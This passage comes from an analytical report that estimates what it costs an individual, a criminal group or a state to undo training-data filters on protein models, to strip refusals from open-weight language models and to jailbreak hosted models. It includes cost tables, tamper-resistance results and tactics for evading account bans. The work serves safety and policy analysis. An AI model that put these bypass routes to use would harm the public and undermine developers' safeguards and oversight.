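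The new training partly reversed the filter's effect. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. Genetic sequences have four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 4, and one that is always right scores 1. On the sequences used in the new training, the median fell from 3.61 to 2.44. That could reflect memorisation, so the more important test used similar sequences that the model hadn't seen. There the median fell from 3.60 to 3.09, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). If the training had no real effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten.

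The set of unseen sequences was small, and the engineer stopped the run while the model was still improving. A longer run might have given a clearer result, but it might also have shown that the improvement carried over poorly. The experiment shows that the procedure has become easy to carry out, but it is weak evidence that the altered model gained a general ability.

An expert had needed several weeks for the earlier version of the experiment. That comparison overstates how much the agent helped, because by 2026 other researchers had published code for training this model further, which the expert hadn't had. Lukosiute's experience as an AI engineer also matters, because the attempt had several false starts and an engineer can spot and fix problems that would stop a complete beginner. Righetti and colleagues acknowledge both points and say that a precise claim would need a controlled study,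 but they are convinced that the agent made the task meaningfully easier, since it did the hard parts itself.

The researchers think the altered model most likely poses little risk at present. They chose it because other public models already perform better on the relevant tasks, so an actor would gain little from it. Spending $760 to alter it therefore added almost no risk. They worry that a more capable model could be released with a filter that is just as easy to undo.

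### What it costs to undo a filter completely

The weekend experiment had no unfiltered version of the same model for comparison, so it couldn't show how much of the lost ability came back. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained both versions for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The team, which included AISI researchers, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without proteins from viruses. It then trained the filtered models further on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones.

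Filtering worked well at first. One test measured how well each model predicted the effect of a mutation on a protein. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved only about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, though the margin of error is wide (13% to 60%), and 99% as much on other proteins. Filtering can therefore remove much of one ability and keep the rest, and it has more effect on larger models.

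But full recovery took at most 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 20 H100-hours, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost at $47 to $79, assuming $4 an hour. At $2.95 an hour, it would be roughly $35 to $60. The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing that filter would also take less than $100 of computing.

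Training the same study's largest model from scratch on 315 billion tokens took about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, by the rule of thumb used for V3. At the researchers' prices and chip efficiency, that costs around $18,500, between 230 and 400 times as much as undoing the filter. The original developers of this type of model trained for more than three times as many steps, which would raise the cost to about $60,000.

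The cost of recovery rises with model size, from under $2 for a model with 150 million weights to about $15 at 650 million and up to $79 at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but they tested none above 3 billion weights. They trained each version only once and used a single type of model, so the trend may not hold elsewhere. Someone might also find a cheaper method than the one they tested.

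The price excludes labour and the search for suitable data. A week of an engineer's time at $250,000 a year costs about $4,800, roughly 60 times the highest estimate for computing. The researchers think it is reasonable to exclude data costs for protein models because most of the relevant data is public, but they warn that this may not be true of other fields.

When they removed only some families of virus from the training data, the model's performance suffered mainly on those families, and it did not generalise to them from the others. This suggests that restricting access to new, hazardous datasets could help, although further training on permitted data recovered part of the ability to predict mutations. Filtering a model's training data offers much weaker protection when the missing data can be downloaded for free.

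The tests measure how well a model handles viral proteins. They don't measure harm, and Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects such scores to biological risk for this class of model.

### What the three budgets buy

| Project | Estimated cost | Main items left out |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model like AlphaFold 2 on 2026 hardware | $50,000 or more | Data, experiments, salaries |
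| Train a 3-billion-weight protein model | $18,500 to $60,000 | Data preparation, experiments, salaries |
| Rebuild one function of a simpler tool with an agent | $13 to $19 an attempt | Data, expert checking |
| Partly undo a filter with an agent | $760 | The engineer's time |
| Fully undo a filter on a 3-billion-weight model | Up to $79 | Finding data, labour |

A person with $1,000 can afford the computing to undo a filter or rebuild a simple tool, but not to train a model like AlphaFold 2. They are likely to lack the knowledge to choose the right data and recognise a good result. Better AI agents will reduce the need for engineering skill sooner than they reduce the need for laboratory evidence.

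The criminal group's $1 million is far too little to build a useful general-purpose model, but it would cover the $400,000 project, so building a specialised model from scratch is a realistic option. The group would still need to recruit people who understand both machine learning and biology, and it would have little reason to build one if a suitable open-weight model already existed.

The state can pay for experiments as well as training. Its advantage is greatest where the data doesn't yet exist, because it can produce it in its own laboratories and keep the results secret. The computing would also attract no attention, since the AlphaFold 2 estimate amounts to about a week on 100 H100s, which any university might rent.

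These costs cover only the model, not an attack. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is one small step on a long pathway. An attacker would still face technical and practical barriers in the physical world, where controls such as DNA synthesis screening apply however cheap the model was.

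For some tasks, a specialised model may soon be unnecessary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* claims that the company's latest general-purpose models match or outperform specialised ones on most of the protein tasks it tested, using only reasoning and ordinary code. However, specialised models still helped supply sequences and select candidates for OpenAI's laboratory tests, and the general-purpose models remained weak at predicting a complete protein structure. If independent researchers confirm the claim, an actor who wants help with protein design could skip both the $400,000 project and the $79 alteration, but would have to bypass the safeguards of a general-purpose model.

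## What it costs to remove the safeguards of an open-weight language model

Removing the refusals of an open-weight language model takes very little money or time. In 2023 researchers removed them from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200, and in 2026 journalists removed them from one of Meta's models in less than ten minutes. Developers can try to make this more expensive by leaving hazardous knowledge out of the training data or by training the model to resist alteration. Data filtering has withstood attacks better in tests, and it can force an attacker to find expert data, which may cost far more than computing.

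### Why refusals come off easily

Refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge beneath them stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* quotes Jain and colleagues, who describe fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that only appear to have changed. An attacker only has to undo the tendency to refuse, which takes a tiny fraction of the training that produced the knowledge.

Removing the safeguards also takes little data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists one study in which about a hundred examples were enough, and another in which fine-tuning on harmless material weakened a model's refusals. A company that adapts a model for its own customers can therefore damage the safeguards by accident.

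Building refusals into a model costs much more than removing them. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) notes that Meta hires hundreds of people to rate its models' answers. An attacker can remove the refusals without repeating any of that work.

### The price since 2023

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) give the best-known figure in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. With a budget of less than $200 and a single chip, they reduced Llama 2-Chat 70B's refusals to about 1% of harmful requests on two benchmarks, and the model kept its general ability on two others. The budget seems to have also covered several smaller models, so $200 is an upper limit for the largest one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* still repeats the figure three years later, but the price is long out of date.

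In July 2024, Volkov removed the safeguards from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes, using less than $2.50 of rented computing. The 8-billion-weight version took five minutes and less than 50 cents. Volkov reports that newer methods cut the computing time by a factor of three to five, although the best time for the larger model is 30 minutes, only a third less than 45. Volkov also describes the computing time falling from hundreds of chip-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

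The computing needed to remove the safeguards from a model of this size costs $2.50, so little that further savings would make no difference to any attacker. The time and skill required have since fallen.

In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions on subjects the original had refused to discuss. The article doesn't give the size of the model or the type of computer, so the result isn't directly comparable with Volkov's. The developer of the software the newspaper used said he had also removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called the general problem "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

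### How much skill it takes

Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, says in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that removing a model's safeguards used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory. Now, he says, anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can do it. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, makes the milder claim in The Irish Times that removal might once have taken a more informed and persistent person but is now much easier for the average person.

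Alice sells safety testing, so Schwartz has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the Financial Times result supports him for at least one model. His $400 laptop is realistic only for small models. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, a 70-billion-weight model takes up 35 gigabytes, far more memory than a cheap laptop has. Someone with such a laptop would have to choose a smaller model or rent a larger machine for an hour.

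Attackers probably save more from no longer needing specialist skill than from the fall in computing prices. Suppose removing the safeguards in 2023 took a specialist one week (an invented figure). At $4,800 a week, labour would have cost 24 times the computing budget of Lermen and colleagues. Software that a newcomer can run removes nearly all of that labour cost. Thousands of altered models also circulate already, so many actors don't need to do the work themselves.

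Removing a model's safeguards is easy, but it gives users access only to the capabilities that the model gained from the developer's training. Users still need enough knowledge of the subject to judge the model's answers.

### Models with more than a trillion weights

These prices are for models with up to 70 billion weights, and the largest open-weight models are much bigger. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and its files take up 1.4 terabytes, according to two articles in the trade outlet Forkast.

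At that size, hardware is expensive again. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 18 of them just to hold the weights. An actor would probably rent three machines with eight chips each, which would cost $71 an hour at an hourly rate of $2.95 per chip. If altering the model took twice as many chips for ten hours, it would cost about $1,400. The doubling and the ten hours are invented figures, so this is only a rough estimate. That would be too much for the individual with $1,000 but would make little difference to a criminal group with $1 million. Running the model on the three machines for 20 hours would cost the group as much as altering it.

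An actor may not need to remove a model's safeguards if they don't block the intended use. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, or from attempting other offensive operations. This implies that an actor would not have to spend anything on removing safeguards for that purpose. The evaluation covered only cyber tasks, so the model may still refuse requests on other subjects. An analyst should find out what a model refuses before estimating the cost of changing it.

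### Removing refusals or starting without them

An actor can avoid refusals by starting with a base model, but the model still needs instruction-tuning, a form of fine-tuning that teaches it to answer questions and follow directions. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang et al., 2026) compared the cost of this route with the cost of removing safeguards.

They fine-tuned three finished assistants, with 3 to 8 billion weights, until the models complied with harmful requests. This took between 1.00 and 1.83 hours on one H200 chip. For the other route, they collected figures for three assistants that other organisations had made from base models:

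- Tulu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 8 billion weights and took 500 H100-hours.
- InfinityInstruct, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has 7 billion weights and took 1,024 H100-hours.
- Orca, from Microsoft, has 13 billion weights and took 2,560 hours on the older A100.

Feng and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuning takes about 270 to 1,400 times as much GPU time as safeguard removal. They calculated both ratios by dividing by the longest of their own runs, 1.83 hours. The upper ratio is too high because they treated all chips as equal, although an A100 does this kind of arithmetic at about a third of the speed of an H100 or H200. Converting Orca's total to roughly 800 H100-hours narrows the range to between 270 and 560.

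The cost of the more expensive route, which the paper calls instruction-tuning "from scratch", excludes pretraining, because all three organisations started with already pretrained weights. By the rule of thumb used for V3, pretraining an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 500,000 chip-hours, a thousand times as many as Tulu's instruction-tuning.

| Work on a model with 8 billion weights | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
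|---|---|---|
| Safeguard removal | 1.83 | $5 |
| Instruction-tuning a base model | 500 | $1,475 |
| Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens (estimate) | 500,000 | $1.5 million |

These costs cover only the final training run and exclude data, labour and failed attempts. Including data costs would widen the gap, because Feng and colleagues expect an actor who starts from a base model to need a large amount of harmful material. But the three assistants are general-purpose products, and their developers trained them on between 940,000 and 5 million examples. An actor who wants help with only one kind of task could manage with fewer, which would narrow the gap.

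Tulu's instruction-tuning costs $1,475, which exceeds the individual's $1,000 budget, while removing safeguards costs almost nothing. Both are cheap for the criminal group. The group would normally choose removal, since removal is quicker and starts from an assistant that the developer has already refined, but it could use instruction-tuning if removal ever becomes difficult.

### Leaving the knowledge out

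Removing a model's refusals helps an attacker only if the model has the relevant knowledge. Developers can filter the training data to try to keep that knowledge out.

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford tested filtering the training data of language models with 6.9 billion weights. They searched the data for terms connected with hazardous biology and flagged every document containing at least two of them. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, more than 8% of the pretraining data. In another version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

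The filtering used less than 1% of the training computation. It occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, which would cost about $8,500 at $2.95 per GPU-hour. This is a small extra expense for a developer who already pays for pretraining.

The researchers then trained each model on 550 billion tokens and tested it with multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In the harder version of the test, where the model couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They performed as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

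The researchers tested the filtered models' tamper resistance by training them further on the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. Tamper resistance is usually measured in training steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights once after a batch of examples. Other researchers had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, and often far fewer. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining had resisted.

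The difference looks much smaller in money. The 10,000 steps took 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $100 at the H100 price. An efficient run could cost less, since the rule of thumb gives only about 9 chip-hours for that much training at 40% of full speed. This fits the estimate by Maiwald and colleagues that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. *Deep Ignorance* accepts that this isn't much, and says that an attacker who can carry out 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to carry out thousands.

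The models were also weak by current standards. The researchers stopped training when the models could answer about half of a standard set of biology questions, and never turned them into assistants. They warn that a better attack might recover more than theirs did. The results are encouraging for filtering, but they don't establish how much it would cost to undo filtering in a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

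Some companies already filter the training data of models they release, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, its open-weight release of August 2025. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI also fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss to be harmful and reported that these versions didn't reach its threshold for high capability. OpenAI was assessing its own product, however, and Bengio and colleagues still see a key gap in the evidence on how well such protections work in the real world.

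### What filtering can't remove

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The questions were designed to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the summary. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt. If the missing information is short and public, an attacker can get around the filter just by looking it up and adding it to the prompt.

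The researchers reply that someone who can find the passage can also read it, so the model may add little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires combining many technical sources, because the person wants the model to do the combining.

A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, helped with this weakness by disrupting the model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the answer was in the prompt. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the information.

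The researchers also trained the model on false information about biological threats, hoping this would work better than filtering alone. It didn't clearly do so, and it often raised the model's scores on the hazardous subject. They suspect that even false text made the model more familiar with biology, which helped it guess.

Filtering training data is also a poor way to prevent harms that don't depend on rare knowledge. Earlier studies found that models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate into producing it. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents that a developer can remove, while a tendency to insult or deceive can develop from ordinary text. If so, filtering could make a model worse at helping with a biological weapon but would do little to stop it from writing scam emails.

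Ethayarajh told the Financial Times that removing dangerous material could leave a model "naive" and unable to recognise malicious use. This matters most for a hosted model, where that ability is one of several defences. It no longer protects anyone once an attacker has removed an open-weight model's refusals.

### From computing to expert data

The main advantage of filtering the training data is that an attacker needs the missing material itself, or something close to it, to restore the hazardous knowledge, and has to know enough to judge the material's quality. Fine-tuning a model on unrelated, harmless text can weaken circuit breaking, but *Deep Ignorance* found that it didn't restore hazardous knowledge in the filtered models.

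The text used to train a model in these attacks can be expensive. The biology text in the experiments came from hazard-related datasets that other researchers had built for safety testing. Producing those datasets and the accompanying tests cost more than $200,000, about 2,000 times the price of the computing in the 10,000-step attack. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and use significant expert time.

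This estimate is uncertain. The $200,000 also paid for test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. But the datasets contain fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material, and the real material could be harder to obtain. Nobody yet knows how the effort spent on a dataset relates to the harmful ability a model gains from it.

The individual could not afford the data if it cost $30,000, which is within the researchers' range. That amount would be 3% of the criminal group's budget, but the group would also have to find a willing expert. A state could use its own scientists. All three would pay much less if the material were already public, as Maiwald and colleagues found for most protein data. If one attacker compiled the material and shared it, or shared a model trained on it, the others would not have to pay for the data.

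Two filters that withstand the same number of training steps can differ greatly in cost to an attacker if one hides textbook facts and the other unpublished laboratory experience.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make the finished model resist alteration. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sort 15 such methods into two groups. Some are meant to stop harmful training from having any effect. Others let the training succeed but make it damage the model's general ability, so the attacker gets a model that complies with harmful requests but answers them poorly.

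Feng and colleagues report some of the strongest results for this approach. Their defence, TokenBuncher, protects against training in which a model tries out answers and receives a score for each. It makes the model's responses to harmful questions so uniform that the scores have little effect on training. It also adds a small disturbance that grows if the attacker keeps training, which makes the model worse at harmful tasks.

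Across three models, TokenBuncher reduced harmful behaviour after an attack by 52.4% on average, compared with 2.7% and 10.1% for two earlier methods, and performance on ordinary tasks fell by only 0.3%. On a larger model with 14 billion weights, an attack raised the unprotected version's score for harmful answers from 2.5% to 45.5% on one benchmark, while the protected version's score stayed at zero. Feng and colleagues also tried several attacks designed to defeat TokenBuncher, and it withstood them.

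If the results hold up, TokenBuncher blocks one cheap kind of attack while barely affecting legitimate users. But the attacks whose costs Feng and colleagues list took at most 1.83 chip-hours, or about $5 of computing, so the results don't show whether the defence would hold against someone who spent $500. The defence is also specific to training with scores, and Feng and colleagues suggest combining it with other methods against an attacker who uses example answers instead.

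Developers commonly report that their defences against tampering withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers have found that the best withstand only several hundred, according to *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a common set of tests. Feng and colleagues' 500-step attack on an 8-billion-weight model took 1.83 chip-hours, so several hundred steps cost a few dollars. This estimate is approximate because steps vary in size, but even ten times that cost would be below $100.

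An attacker can decide how long to train a model after its developer has chosen a defence and released it. Zloczower and colleagues continued an attack on six defences across four models, and all 72 runs against protected models ended with a more harmful model than the one released. However, one defence kept harm low on one model, and some runs also damaged the model's general ability.

Even if no amount of training could undo a defence, an attacker could instruction-tune the base model if the developer has also published it. This is the next cheapest route, at about $1,500 for a model with 8 billion weights. A defence that the developer adds to the finished assistant does not protect the base model. Data filtering protects both, because it takes place during pretraining. Neither measure helps if an attacker can download an equally capable model from another developer that has no such protection.

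## What it costs to get round the safeguards of a hosted model

Experts have needed several hours, or about $1,000 of labour, to jailbreak the best-protected hosted models, and a few minutes to jailbreak less protected ones. The attacker has to repeat this work each time the company hosting the model blocks the method.

### What each layer adds

Getting round a hosted model's safeguards mainly takes time and involves risk, rather than requiring computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a safety document published with the model in September 2026, describes the layers of safeguards around this leading model.

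Trained refusals add labour because the attacker has to keep searching for an input that works. OpenAI tested these refusals with its other safeguards off. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For high-risk biology prompts, the refusal rate rose from 5.8% to 97.3%. These comparisons favour the new model because OpenAI generated the prompts specifically to beat older ones. However, half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra's scores can't be explained only by training against the same attacker.

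Filters add to the work of getting round safeguards, because a separate system may still block an input that gets the model to comply. OpenAI's filters work in two stages. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether to block the answer. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through while a further check runs.

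These layers add more protection when they don't share weaknesses. Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of passing each of three layers. One attempt in a thousand passes all three if the layers fail independently, but one in ten does if any attempt that passes one layer also passes the others. For this reason, OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

Account checks add delay and identify the user. OpenAI allows vetted security researchers to use Astra with fewer restrictions. On tasks that involved writing programs to prove a software flaw is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% with its standard safeguards and 92% with vetted access. A trusted account would be valuable to an attacker, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for. But an attacker would have to get the account by deceiving the company or stealing one from a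 real researcher, and monitoring continues afterwards.

People who try to bypass a hosted model's safeguards also risk being detected and banned. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it automatically or by hand, then restrict, suspend or ban it. OpenAI can also apply stricter refusals to a suspicious account, so failed attempts can make later ones harder. Businesses that build products on the model can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

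The more an attacker uses a hosted model, the more likely they are to be caught. OpenAI worries more about persistent questioning than about a single harmful answer, because it expects someone planning a biological attack to need repeated help with problems at several stages. If each session had a 2% chance of triggering a ban (an invented figure), an attacker would have a 36% chance of completing 50 sessions without being banned.

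Companies can't tighten these layers indefinitely, because legitimate researchers ask similar questions. SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. Astra still answered about one in six of the requests it should have refused, although such answers can differ greatly in how much risk they carry.

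### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known measurements of how much work an attack takes come from the UK's AISI, whose researchers work with leading companies to test safeguards by posing as attackers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. For each system, an expert red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses, looked for a universal jailbreak covering requests about biological misuse. The jailbreak had to make the model comply with a high proportion of the harmful requests it had been trained to refuse.

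The expert needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one. The report's "40x" comes from this difference, since seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes. The UK government described the change as a rise from minutes to several hours between model generations.

Some of that rise occurred because the expert broke the earlier system with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new attack for the later one. The 10 minutes therefore cover finding and applying an existing method, while the seven hours include the time spent inventing one. If somebody published the newer attack and the company didn't block it, the next attacker might need only minutes too.

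An outsider would probably have needed longer than AISI's staff. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and access to its internal safety monitors' reasoning. It had also switched off some protections and enforcement so that the testers could examine individual parts. AISI doesn't name the systems in its comparison, so it is unclear whether the seven-hour test involved such access. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

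AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. The answers these attacks extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. But the timing comparison measured only whether the models complied, and AISI cautions that compliance doesn't show whether the information was correct or whether a novice could have used it.

### Why one figure won't do for all models

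The time needed to break safeguards varies so much that an analyst needs to know the model and the subject before using any of these figures. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies also said that the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours among recent models from different companies.

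Assuming a specialist's rate of $150 an hour, the biology bypass would cost $750 and the others $25. AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests directly, in which case the attacker pays nothing for a jailbreak.

There is only weak evidence that more intelligent models are harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large improvements in resistance to companies' deliberate spending on filters and extra training. The cost of a jailbreak therefore depends mostly on what the company chose to protect, and even a very capable model can be cheap to jailbreak.

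### Results from 2026

Newer tests suggest that the best-protected models became harder to break in 2026, while some leading models remained easy to break. FAR.AI, an AI research non-profit, tested four models under identical conditions. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

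The researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks, and ran every attack against each model. The counts come from the organisation's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
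|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The last two prices are minimums because FAR.AI's search never succeeded against those models. Finding a jailbreak this way would cost more than $14,200. For Grok 4.5, the price fell to $24 when the attack had to work only on cyber requests.

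Expertise made a large difference against the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks worked as universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. FAR.AI's prices are for a low-effort attacker who already has its toolkit. A skilled attacker might pay less, but the prices leave out the work of building the toolkit. If a specialist took 100 hours (an invented figure) to build a similar one, that would add $15,000 at $150 an hour, far more than the $58.

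FAR.AI warns against treating the prices as market prices. It left out more complex and expensive attacks, so a zero in the table doesn't mean a model is secure. It also didn't test whether the answers would have been useful to a real attacker.

AISI has still broken a well-protected model since the new safeguards arrived. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The earlier test in the trends report took seven hours, but it concerned biology, which companies had defended most heavily. A similar time for a hacking request suggests that strong protection had spread to a second subject.

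OpenAI hired four outside firms to look for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra and told them which safeguard had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI required an attack to get past its policies and also considered how much of the model's ability remained. OpenAI's own staff did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company says it then added protections against them. Unlike outside attackers, the staff could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

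One part of OpenAI's automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100 chips or their equivalent. If an A100 does a third of the work of an H100, that would cost roughly $200,000 at the late-2026 rent of $2.95 an hour for an H100. This covers only running the model under attack, and it is the total for a whole programme of tests, not the price of one jailbreak. It shows how much a company can spend searching for jailbreaks before an attacker begins. OpenAI still considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

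The improvement hasn't been steady. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the refusals of its next models "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". In December a tracker run by the AI safety company Gray Swan showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

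These results support the view that the strongest systems now take more effort to bypass, but they don't extend AISI's 40-fold figure, because hours of expert work, dollars spent on automated search and the number of firms that failed are different measures. Automation may also have reduced the labour needed, since in February 2026 AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

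### How to read a bounty

Some companies run bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report ways past the safeguards. AISI describes them as a way to find and defend against attacks that are spreading online. The company decides how much to offer people willing to report a jailbreak, so the reward is not a market price for one.

Suppose 100 people each spend 20 hours trying to jailbreak a model for a $20,000 bounty, and one succeeds. At $150 an hour, the winner's labour cost $3,000 and everyone's together cost $300,000. The first figure underestimates the effort required because it leaves out the failed attempts, and the second overestimates it if most participants were beginners. Neither figure can be worked out from the size of the bounty. To interpret a bounty result, an analyst needs to know how many people took part, how long they worked, what counted as success and whether they risked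 a ban. An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of security if few skilled people tried for it, and a criminal with a working jailbreak may prefer to keep it secret.

### Paying for the same access again

How long a jailbreak keeps working depends largely on how soon the company learns about it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. With better reporting, each jailbreak would stop working sooner, which would raise the attacker's yearly cost even if the first one were no harder to find.

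Banning an attacker's account sets them back less than fixing the weakness they exploited, because their method still works after a ban. They need a new account, and perhaps a new identity and means of payment, but don't have to repeat the technical work.

At AISI's figure of seven hours and the assumed rate of $150 an hour, each bypass costs $1,050. The yearly total depends on how long each bypass keeps working.

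| Working life of each jailbreak | Bypasses needed in a year | Expert hours | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | 7 | $1,050 |
| Three months | 4 | 28 | $4,200 |
| One month | 12 | 84 | $12,600 |
| One week | 52 | 364 | $54,600 |

Suppose the company also bans one account a week, and replacing it takes $20 and half an hour of work. Each ban then costs $95, or $4,940 over the year. With monthly fixes as well, the total is $17,540, before usage fees.

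The table assumes that every new bypass takes as long as the first. An attacker who has learned how a system works might find the next one faster, or might only need to change the old one slightly. But when OpenAI's testers tried systematic variations of established attacks on GPT-6 Astra, none produced a successful exploit on the benchmark they used. The cost per bypass could also rise as the company blocks whole families of attack. Davies expects both sides to keep adapting, with attacks becoming more complex wherever dedicated adversaries keep trying.

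Sharing a jailbreak reduces the cost for each user. If one person spends $12,600 a year on keeping a jailbreak working and sells access to 100 customers, the labour costs $126 per customer, and the customers don't need the skill to find a jailbreak themselves. But the company has more chances to notice a method that a hundred people are using. If that cut the working life of each jailbreak from a month to a week, the cost per customer would rise to $546, which is still about half the cost of a single seven-hour bypass.

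The individual with $1,000 can't quite afford to hire an expert for even one bypass of the stronger system. They could try it themselves, but if a novice took ten times as long as an expert (an invented figure), replacing a jailbreak every month would take 840 hours a year, or about 16 hours a week. They can easily afford to break a model for $58 if they can assemble the tools. For the criminal group, $12,600 is just over 1% of its $1 million, and it could recover the money by selling access.

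The state can easily pay for weekly replacements, so its main risk is exposure. An attack that works on 80% of requests would meet FAR.AI's threshold, but 1,000 requests would leave about 200 failures that the company could examine.

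## Comparing the routes for the same capability

Volkov removed the safeguards of a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model with $2.50 of computing. Bypassing those of a well-protected hosted model takes about $1,050 of expert labour, or 420 times as much, but it gives temporary use of one of the strongest models in the world rather than a permanent copy of a model from 2024. A fair comparison must also adjust for any ability the model loses when its safeguards are removed or bypassed, the gap between open-weight and hosted models, running costs and exposure.

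### Ability lost along the way

A model may perform worse after a jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They needed questions with known answers to measure it, so they trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, jailbroke them and marked their answers. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92%, which would make a jailbreak poor value even at a very low price.

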